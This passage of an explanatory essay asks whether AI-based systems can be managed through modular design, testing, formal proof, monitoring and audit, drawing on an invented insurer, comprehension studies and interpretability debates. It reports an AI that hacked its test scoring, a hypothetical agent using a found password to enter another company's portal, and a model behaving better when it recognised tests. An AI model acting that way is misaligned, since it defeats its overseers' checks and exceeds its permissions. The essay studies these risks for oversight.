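# Can complex AI-based systems be understood and managed through modularity, monitoring and testing?

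## AI-based systems and the ways of managing them

An AI-based system combines at least one trained model with ordinary software, data, tools and people. A spam filter is a small example, while chatbots and the systems that make cars brake for pedestrians are larger. Engineers have long managed large software systems by dividing them into parts, testing them, proving some of their properties, monitoring them in use and letting outsiders inspect them. The methods were developed for programs that people wrote line by line and could read with patience. Engineers and regulators disagree about how far these methods apply to systems containing trained models, which are not written or readable in that way.

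### Weights in place of instructions

A conventional program is a list of instructions. To pick out suspicious insurance claims, a programmer might write a rule that sends a claim to a person if the amount exceeds €5,000 and the policy is less than 30 days old. If a customer asks why her claim went to a person, someone can find that rule in the program and read it to her.

A trained model does the same job with numbers. In the simplest case the software turns a claim into a list of measurements x₁ to xₙ (the amount, the age of the policy, the number of earlier claims), multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

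score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A training program, not a person, sets the weights w and the constant b. It starts from arbitrary values, computes the score for an old claim whose outcome the company knows, and measures the error L. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. After many passes over many claims, the errors stop shrinking, and the final values determine the model's behaviour.

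A person can still read a model with ten weights. If the weight on the amount is large and positive, the model rates bigger claims as more suspicious. Most current models, though, are neural networks, which stack many such sums in layers. Each layer's output becomes the next layer's input, so the meaning of any one weight depends on the others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that these networks learn their own features from the data. The early layers of an image model may respond to edges, while deeper layers combine edges into faces. Such networks can have billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge, and that no human can easily decipher the web of connections.

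A developer who has a trained model's weights can replay every multiplication behind a decision but cannot find a line of code that gives the reason for it. Interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal computations produce its behaviour, exists because of this gap. *Wasted large language models* (2026) credits the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy with popularising the contrast between written code and trained weights in 2017, when he called them "Software 1.0" and "Software 2.0".

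*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes an exception to this contrast, in which an AI model wrote the weights of small game-playing networks directly from the games' known rules. The written weights were more robust than learned ones. A network trained by imitation solved 92% of its training levels in their original appearance, but only 13% when nothing except their appearance changed. The same kind of change lowered the result for the written weights by about one percentage point. However, the method only works when the rules are already known. Nobody can write out the rules for reading a crumpled garage invoice, which is why companies train models for such work.

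### Where the model ends and the system begins

For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters (the weights and similar numbers) and their architecture, which is the arrangement of computations that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that joins these to any other components. A chatbot's weights therefore belong to the model. The system also includes the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation and any database from which the chatbot fetches documents. A user's question is an input and belongs to neither the model nor the system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models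 with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

The boundary between model and system has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. Sun and colleagues also describe a Chinese case in which the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application rather than the underlying model, because the application's components had drawn out the material.

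An AI-based system is mostly ordinary software, with only a small share of code that does the learning. *A Metrics-Oriented Architectural Model to Characterize Complexity on Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Ferreira, 2025) sorts the components into six subsystems, including one for acquiring data and one for releasing new versions. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026), the learned component includes the model, the pipeline that turns incoming data into a form the model accepts, and sometimes a step that converts the model's output for the next program.

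Lewis and colleagues also sorted the qualities that engineers might want from such software into 80 groups, and judged that 10 of them can be tested only on the whole system. One is whether a product can share a computer with other products without harming them. The researchers also surveyed 22 practitioners about what they test or ought to test, and accuracy and related qualities led by a wide margin, with about 19% of the answers. The survey is small, but the focus on accuracy it suggests matters because a model can be accurate while the system that uses it still pays a customer the wrong amount.

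### Interfaces, specifications and agents

The parts of a system connect through interfaces, which specify the inputs each part accepts and what other parts can rely on it to do with them. A payment program, for example, might accept a policy number and an amount in euros, then either make a bank transfer or return an error message. Learned parts fit poorly into this arrangement because their uncertainty can be lost at the interface. A model that reads invoices returns an amount that is probably right, but the next program receives only the figure, with no indication that it might be wrong.

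*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using assume–guarantee contracts to keep the uncertainty in the interface. Under such a contract, a component guarantees a certain behaviour as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. For a learned component, the guarantee may be a probability or a range. For example, an invoice reader's contract might guarantee that, if the scan is legible, the true amount lies within the stated range 99 times in 100. The next program can then ask a person when the range is wide.

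A specification is a statement of correct behaviour precise enough for someone to judge whether a given behaviour is right or wrong. "Never pay more than the policy limit" is a specification, but "Treat customers fairly" only becomes one once somebody defines what counts as fair. A system can also meet a specification that is itself wrong. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe an AI system that found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and passed the tests without solving the intended problems. Its written reasoning included the words "let's hack". Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. Some developers of general-purpose models now publish long documents about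 intended behaviour, which they call specifications or constitutions. Much of their content takes judgement to apply, so only parts of these documents are specifications in the strict sense.

An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. While a chatbot might draft a letter for a person to send, an agent can send the letter itself, read the reply and choose what to do next. Casper and Mindermann report that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots, so a model with a good safety record in conversation may still behave unsafely once it has tools.

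### An invented insurer

As a hypothetical example, an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day. An agent built on a language model, which processes and produces text, reads the forms, photographs, invoices and emails that customers send. It writes a short description of the damage, enters the date and the amount, and can email a customer or a garage when something is missing. A second trained model gives each claim a fraud score between 0 and 1. A payment program with fixed rules then pays the claim at once if the policy is in force, the amount is at most €2,000 and the fraud score is below 0.7. Otherwise, the claim goes to a human claims handler.

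Real insurers have built similar systems. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. In under five minutes, seven agents check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, calculate the payment and summarise the case. An employee then decides on the payment. Unlike Nemo, the invented insurer's system pays small claims with no person involved. Allianz is also developing agents with the AI company Anthropic for motor and health insurance.

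Its system could go wrong in at least four ways. The simplest is that the agent misreads a document, for example by mistaking a garage's estimate for its final invoice or reading €1,840 as €184.0. At 10,000 claims a day, one such error per thousand claims means ten wrong files a day, or 3,650 a year.

The kind of claims can also change. The fraud model learned from old claims, in which a cluster of similar claims from one postcode was usually a sign of organised fraud. If a hailstorm then dents four thousand cars in an afternoon, the fraud scores rise and honest customers wait for weeks. The model has not changed, but the new claims differ from its training data. Bengio and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution failure.

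A bad interaction between parts is harder to spot. Suppose the insurer updates the agent, and the new version writes clearer descriptions of the damage. The fraud model was trained on muddled descriptions, and muddle raised a claim's fraud score. Scores now fall for all claims, and the payment program pays some that a handler would have stopped. Each part would still pass its own tests, because the agent's descriptions are accurate, the fraud model works on the text it was trained on, and the payment program follows its rules.

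Finally, the agent could exceed its task. It has been instructed to complete the file, but a garage does not answer its emails. In an old message the agent finds a password for the garage's customer portal, logs in and downloads the invoice. The file is complete and the amount is correct, but nobody authorised the agent to enter another company's computers. Casper and Mindermann report a growing number of incidents with agents, which makes this behaviour more plausible.

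### Five methods

Each of the usual methods of managing software answers a different question, and they apply at different times.

| Method | What people do | Question it answers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular design | Divide the system into modules: parts that a team can build, test and replace through a stated interface without knowledge of their inside | Can we change or check one part without studying the whole? | Design, and every later change |
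| Testing | Run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with the specification | Does it behave correctly in these cases? | Before release, and after each change |
| Formal proof | Show by mathematics, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a program meets a specification for every input the proof covers | Can it ever break this rule? | Before use |
| Runtime monitoring | Attach a device that observes the system while it works and raises an alarm or intervenes | Is something going wrong now? | During use |
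| Audit | Have someone other than the team that built the system examine it, or its maker, against stated criteria | Do the maker's claims hold up? | Before release, at intervals, or after an incident |

Casper and Mindermann arrange most of this work in the usual order of safety engineering: specify the desired behaviour, build the system, verify it, then monitor it and intervene while it runs. At the insurer, modular design would let a team replace the fraud model without rewriting the payment program. A test on a few thousand old invoices with known amounts would show roughly how often the agent misreads them. Because the payment program is short and its rules are explicit, it is feasible to prove that it never pays more than €2,000 without human involvement.

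No comparable proof is available for the agent. Nobody has defined mathematically what it means to read an invoice correctly, and Casper and Mindermann judge that present methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable models. Monitoring can work without such a proof. An alarm that sounds when the share of high fraud scores doubles in a morning would catch the hailstorm case, whatever the cause inside the model. A monitor on the agent's actions might catch the login at the garage, if somebody had thought to watch for logins. An auditor could ask whether the company had ever tested the agent and the fraud model together.

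Understanding the insurer's system means being able to explain why it treated a claim as it did and to predict how it will treat a new kind of claim. Managing it means keeping wrong payments rare, noticing them soon and limiting the cost of each. Companies already manage many things they do not understand. For example, no insurer can trace how an experienced claims handler judges a photograph of a dented door, but her manager checks a sample of her files and caps the sum she may approve alone. However, fifty handlers make different mistakes, while one model can repeat the same mistake in every file it processes. At 10,000 files a day, it can make a great many mistakes before anyone checks. The question is therefore whether people can understand such a system and, if they cannot, whether they can still manage it.

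## Whether complexity is outrunning understanding

People who worry that AI-based systems are becoming too complex to understand are comparing complexity with understanding, and neither has an agreed unit. There are several measures of complexity, and they can give different results for the same object. Understanding also has several senses, and a person can understand a system in one sense but not in the others.

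### Three measures of complexity

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of components. Suppose an insurer keeps a lookup table with the price of every spare part for every model of car. The table has ten million rows, so it is very complex by this measure. But the rows are independent, so a clerk can correct the price of a door mirror and check it without reading or changing any other row.

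Density of interaction is a measure of how far the parts depend on one another. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the density is the share of those pairs in which a change to one part alters what the other does. For the price table it is zero. For a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, it is one, because the only two moving parts pull on each other all the time. Physicists can write its equations of motion in a few lines, but nobody can forecast a hard-swinging double pendulum for long. A small error δ₀ in the measured starting position grows roughly as

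δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. If errors grow tenfold each second, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely buys only three more seconds of forecast.

Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest adequate description. In the strict mathematical version, the complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest computer program p that prints it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : p prints x }

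Engineers rarely need exact reproduction, so a description is adequate for them if its outputs stay within an error that the user can tolerate. The double pendulum has a short description, and so does a multiplication table with ten million entries, since one line of code can generate them all. The price table has no short description, because the prices follow no single rule and a program that printed them would have to contain most of them. No general method finds the shortest program, so the length of a known description is only an upper limit on the complexity.

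A large trained network scores high on all these measures. A single layer that joins 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each output depends on every input. As for length, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the weights of advanced models fill terabytes. They doubt that anyone could capture such a model's behaviour in a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, a much smaller model would probably have been enough.

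File size is only an upper limit, though, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. Even a much shorter description may explain nothing. For example, take a chess network that learned by playing against itself. With enough computing power, someone could in principle regenerate every weight from the rules of chess, a small training program and some starting values, without learning why the network sacrifices a bishop.

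A system can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is readable. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this problem for systems built from written logical rules. People may be able to follow 200 such rules, but it is much less clear that they could follow 100,000, even if each one made sense on its own.

### Predicting, explaining and changing

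Understanding a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, to explain the inner steps that produce its behaviour, or to change it without causing unforeseen harm. The second ability does not guarantee the first, since a physicist can completely explain a double pendulum's motion but cannot predict it ten seconds ahead.

Some drugs have predictable effects even though their mechanisms are unknown. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, quotes the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, which states that its mechanism is unknown. Doctors can still predict its usual effect from trials. But a chemist who wants a version with fewer side effects has to make variants and test them, because she has no theory of which part of the molecule to alter.

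How predictable a system is depends on the level of detail. People can predict that a strong chess engine will beat a club player, but they cannot reliably predict its next move. Anyone who could would play as well as the engine. Some engines search through possible moves by written rules, and their programmers can explain that procedure in full but still cannot foresee the move. They test whether a change improves such an engine by having the old and new versions play each other thousands of times.

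For software teams, the practical sense of understanding matters most. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team on Storey's entrepreneurship course that built a product quickly but got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. A team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely. Storey does not expect any one person to understand a whole system, and no large project has ever worked that way. The invented insurer lacked this shared understanding when a new agent's clearer descriptions of damage lowered the fraud scores.

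### Intellectual debt

Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people accumulate when they use answers they cannot yet explain. His standard example is aspirin, discovered in 1897 but not explained until 1995. He models the term on technical debt, the future cost of hasty changes to software. A company can pay off technical debt by spending money to rebuild the software. Intellectual debt is harder to pay off because it requires a discovery, which money does not guarantee.

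Zittrain describes machine learning as extending the drug industry's method of trial and error to almost every field. He worries, among other things, about unusual inputs. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser then classified it as guacamole with full confidence. The recogniser had been right about ordinary cats, but its builders could not predict where it would fail because they had no theory of what makes something a cat.

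Another worry is how such systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book listed on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of a competitor's, while the competitor charged 127.059% of the first seller's price. Together, the two rules raised both prices by nearly 27% each full round. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in about 44 rounds. Neither rule involved machine learning, and each seller could have explained its own rule in a sentence.

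*We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, applies Zittrain's idea to testing. As AI systems multiply and interact with people, the number of tests needed to find the consequences becomes unmanageable. Ten components form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. These figures are a worst case, however. Most of the combinations need no test if most components cannot affect one another, a condition close to what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

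Zittrain does not oppose using unexplained answers, and he thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He proposes that society keep a kind of balance sheet of where it relies on such answers, and that academics get access to the data and algorithms behind the widely used ones.

### The argument that people are losing control

These ideas support a short argument about AI-based systems:

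1. Their complexity is rising fast.
2. The understanding of their developers and regulators is rising more slowly.
3. People cannot manage what they do not understand.

The conclusion that people are losing control of these systems follows only if "understand" means the same thing throughout the argument. Evidence that developers cannot explain a model's mechanism would matter little if managing the model required only predicting its behavior.

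### How fast complexity is rising

It is easier to measure how fast people produce software with AI than how complex that software is. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a trial at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved programming problems 42.3% faster with an AI assistant. Storey judges that AI can now generate code faster than developers can read or understand it. Writing code faster makes larger programs likely, but the speed of writing does not measure their size.

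Lines of code do not capture how large AI models are. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company's researchers found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and Anthropic's most capable models were already more complicated.

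Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who studied complexity in organisms and machines, give a general reason to expect growth of this kind, in an account summarised by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger. Simple designs can perform the basic function, but they break when conditions change. Engineers add mechanisms to make them robust, the mechanisms fail in new ways, and engineers add more mechanisms to handle those failures. If the insurer installed an alarm for sudden jumps in fraud scores, staff would soon want an exception for known storms, and then a check that fraudsters were not exploiting the exception.

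This evidence concerns the number of parts and the length of the description. It is much weaker on how densely those parts interact, which matters most to anyone who has to change a system. A company's share of AI-written code, for example, doesn't measure how tangled the code is. Storey even expects AI to reduce some of the mess, because it can tidy old code, write tests and review changes. A program could therefore double in length and still become easier to modify. There is some evidence that systems are growing quickly in size, but it is only plausible that they are also becoming more entangled as quickly.

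### How well developers understand code that AI wrote

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for their present or future work. Several experiments have tried to measure this gap.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave three small programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice, to 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one solution alone, produced another with the help of an AI chat, and only read the description of the remaining task. The researchers then planted errors in the code, for instance by turning a plus into a minus, and asked the participants to find them. Nobody had warned them about this part, so they had no special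 reason to study their code while writing it.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the AI chat | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The unseen code contained five errors and the other code contained four, so the times are not strictly comparable. After adjusting for the task, the order and the participants' skill, the researchers estimated 32.5 seconds per error in people's own code, 41.6 in AI-assisted code and 87.2 in unseen code. People understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's.

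The difference looks larger when speed is included. Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to produce a solution with AI and nearly 25 without it, so they produced 70% more code per hour with AI. If we assume, very roughly, that the share of errors found equals the share of code understood, the amount of code a developer understood per hour would rise by about half, while the amount she did not understand would almost triple. These tasks are too small to support a forecast, but the calculation illustrates how developers can understand more code than before while the amount they don't understand grows faster.

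The participants did not use the time they saved to check more carefully. Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference in the screen recordings between how people verified the two kinds of code. In interviews, ten participants admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Several expected the gap to widen with larger programs. The chat used a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off. People therefore had to correct it more often than they would a current model, and making corrections is one way people get to know code.

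In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to present practice by testing an agent. They asked 54 students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited their files directly, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and with fewer mistakes, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their programs without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but this advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's first version.

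One detail of that experiment weakens the pessimistic reading. The agent users were worse at recalling what their code contained and at saying what a passage was for. But they were not clearly worse at predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a passage, which is closer to what a maintainer needs to know.

Other experiments measured what people learn or remember. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers worked with an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, those with AI help averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) found higher coding scores with ChatGPT than without it (89% against 69%), but lower recall immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). In *Faster but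 Not Wiser* (2025), programmers extended an existing program faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, but understood the program no better and no worse.

Some AI tools are also good at explaining code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code the AI has just generated. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who used an ordinary AI chat in their editor. Both groups had AI, so the result suggests that better tools improve understanding, but not that using AI is better than reading code unaided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gains went to people who asked for explanations,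 while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more diligent.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit when 20 novices read short programs with and without an AI chat, but scores were close to the maximum either way, so the test could hardly have detected one. The researchers also timed how quickly participants pressed a button when a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated, which it did every few seconds. Responses were 11.2% slower with AI available, a sign of greater mental effort, yet participants did not report working harder. If people misjudge their effort in this way, a team's impression that it understands its code is weak evidence that it does.

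AI can check code as well as explain it. An automatic reviewer can catch errors before they reach customers, even if no one understands the program. This makes the software more reliable, but the team now depends on the reviewer, and someone has to measure how often it is wrong. Storey warns in particular against letting AI write documentation that no one absorbs, because the team then appears to understand a system that it does not.

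The experiments therefore support the claim that understanding lags behind, at least for individuals who hand over the work and do not study the result. People who ask for explanations or write part of the code themselves lose less understanding, so the experiments do not show that the lag is inevitable. Most participants were students working for an hour or two, and a professional team that maintains one program for years might do better or worse. None of the experiments tested regulators, whose understanding also depends on their staff and legal powers.

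### Whether management requires a mechanism

The debate over whether people can manage what they do not understand centres on interpretability, especially mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts with known functions. Amodei argues that developers who cannot see how a model works cannot predict all of its harmful behaviours, and so cannot rule them out. They can test the model, but he thinks testing is least reliable for deception, because a deceptive model would behave well in the test. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. His long-term aim is something like a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected it within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

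Amodei supports this with an exercise in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, though his wording suggests that teams could also succeed without them. Amodei also lists things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes, and adds that people sometimes control them.

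Hendrycks and Hiscott base their objection on that kind of system. They classify AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. People can only work with short explanations, and a short description of a terabyte-sized model leaves out the odd cases, where much of the danger lies. They add that more than a decade of work has produced little of practical use, a record that depends on technical results about what networks contain. They think safety can progress without a mechanistic account, and they recommend working from the top down instead, for example by identifying broad patterns of activity that go with honesty and then strengthening or weakening them.

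Their point about odd cases also counts against their own proposal, because a broad pattern that represents honesty is a short description too and can fail in the same rare situations. Their demand for brevity is also too strict. An aircraft's maintenance manual runs to thousands of pages, but mechanics can use it because they can look up one part at a time. Whether anyone could write such a manual for a neural network depends on whether the network has parts that people can study separately.

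*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the field has already led to several practical improvements, including better image classifiers and better ways of steering language models. But most of these improve model performance, which is not why Amodei wants interpretability.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he announced that his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The results had disappointed them, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length or act as agents. The team now picks a concrete problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures progress on a task that stands in for the real goal.

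The leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising that it was probably in a test, and it behaved accordingly. Anthropic's researchers located a pattern in its internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though the researchers could not explain how most of the network worked. The paper calls this sort of knowledge "highly-incomplete but useful".

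Critics object to the measurable tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with the change of direction but notes that the plan gives researchers no way to notice when a task has stopped tracking the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who pursue a metric will end up neglecting understanding. Under the original post, one reader said that Newton and Darwin could not have known in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both may be right, because a modest step can fix next month's test, but developers would need a deeper theory to identify failures they have not thought of.

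To manage a system, people need some knowledge that bears on the failure they want to prevent, but the Claude example shows that they don't always need to know its mechanism. Often an error rate is enough. MITRE describes a British government scheme that used voice recognition to detect cheating in English tests for immigrants. Officials did not know how often the software was wrong, and undertrained employees checked the recordings it flagged. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. Testing the software on recordings of known speakers would have helped those officials much more than an explanation of its inner workings.

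### Medicine, organisations and rare disasters

Defenders of present practice can point to medicine. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it worked, relying on trials, dose limits and reports of side effects. Organisations manage employees in a similar way, by checking samples of their work and limiting what they can approve. If these methods are good enough for drugs and employees, they might be good enough for AI models.

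These methods let people learn from failures, so they work only when somebody notices a failure in time and can put it right. The insurer's agent misreads about ten invoices a day. A manager who samples the files will see the pattern within weeks and can pay customers what they are owed. But the agent might enter a garage's computer only once a year and leave no sign of it in the claim, and no later correction can undo the entry. MIRI quotes an engineer's warning that in safety-related work it is often impossible to rectify a wrong decision, which is why he wanted systems that experts could inspect. For Zittrain, whether to trust an unexplained model depends on the stakes. He would happily eat a pizza made from such a model's recipe, but is much more wary of its health advice.

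Medicine itself only partly meets these conditions. According to Zittrain, companies often learn how new drugs interact only after selling them, when patients come to harm. But aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1897, so a century of experience still applies to it. A company can replace the model behind a product several times a year, and each replacement makes some of the earlier experience less relevant. Unlike aspirin, models also face people who want to defeat them. Fraudsters, for example, have an incentive to look for a photograph or invoice that fools an insurer's AI agent.

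The British visa cases show a further difficulty. The failures continued even though they were numerous, and the people they harmed did not run the system. An organisation can learn from frequent errors only if someone with the authority to act hears about them.

Companies can create some of these conditions deliberately. The insurer's €2,000 limit keeps the cost of a misread invoice small, and regular sampling helps a manager find misreadings. Neither measure stops an agent from using a password it finds in an old email. To prevent that, the insurer would have to know in advance when the agent tends to exceed its task, or build the system so that the agent cannot log in anywhere without permission.

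## Dividing a system into modules

Engineers divide a system into modules so they have less to understand at one time. This works only if the parts of the system have little effect on one another. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained the advantage of modules with a story about two watchmakers.

### Simon's watchmakers

Tempus and Hora both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the group he is working on.

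Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043 (roughly once in 23,000 attempts). Hora needs 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten undisturbed additions and has a probability of success of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

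Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. His shortcut charges Hora about five parts' worth of work per attempt, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The exact figure comes from the expected number of additions N needed to get k undisturbed ones in a row, where p is the chance of interruption:

N(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions to finish a watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000. At ten seconds a part, Hora would take a little over three hours, while Tempus would need almost nine months of continuous work.

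Simon was mainly interested in how complex organisms could evolve, and he warned against taking the number seriously. In the story, Hora's method works because a finished group stays finished. Likewise, a software module that has passed its tests must keep working after a team connects it to other modules.

### Near-decomposability and the number of tests

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls, with each room divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Uneven temperatures even out within a room in hours, but between rooms they take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and responds only to the other rooms' average temperatures in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

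More precisely, let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. The system is nearly decomposable if rᵢⱼ is large only for cubicles in the same room and is below a small number ε for cubicles in different rooms. Simon pointed out that very few conceivable systems have this property, although he thought it was common in nature. In a later version of *The Architecture of Complexity*, published as a chapter, he asked whether the world is built this way or whether people fail to notice and understand the parts that are not.

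Near-decomposability also determines how much testing a system needs. Suppose a system has ten parts with ten possible states each. If the parts are independent, a team can check each part in each of its states, which takes 100 checks. If every combination of states might matter, the team has to check all 10¹⁰, or ten billion, which would take almost four months at a thousand checks a second. If the team can establish that parts interact only in pairs, it needs to test 45 pairs in 100 combinations each, or 4,500 checks.

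Simon gives a similar example of a safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, they would need only 500.

### Hiding decisions that are likely to change

Near-decomposability describes a good division of a system but not how to find one. David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, proposed that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change. Dividing programs into modules was already common, and Parnas observed that the systems people cited as problem cases were often highly modular.

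He compared two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. For example, the line "hail damage claims" also appears as "damage claims hail" and "claims hail damage".

Parnas thought most programmers would write one module for each step of the work: reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing them. These modules share tables in memory, so every module depends on the layout of the tables. In Parnas's own design, only a storage module depends on how the text is laid out. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line seven.

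| Decision that may change | Modules affected if each is a step | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Storage |
| Keeping an index of rotated lines, not full copies | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sorting everything before printing begins | Sorting, output | Sorting |

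Hiding decisions slows the program, because it constantly switches between modules. Parnas suggested that a tool could merge the modules in the finished program while programmers continued to work with the separate versions. The index program is small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas acknowledged that he was making a subjective judgement when he said his design was easier to understand. He also found a mistake in the design: the rotation module had to deliver lines in a particular order that no other module needed, which ruled out some later improvements. He supported his approach with an earlier project, a translator for a programming notation. The same division into modules had worked there for both a compiler, which translates a whole program before it runs, and several kinds of interpreter, which carry out a program as they read it.

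### Why trained models make poor modules

Parnas's method depends on an interface that states everything other modules may rely on. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on Google's experience to argue that trained models make the boundaries between modules hard to maintain. Companies train models for work whose rules they cannot write out, so they cannot fully specify the model either.

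*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates the difference with a tax program. For a given income, the deductions are either right or wrong, so engineers can trace an incorrect tax return to the module at fault. Repairing that module may expose another fault that was already there.

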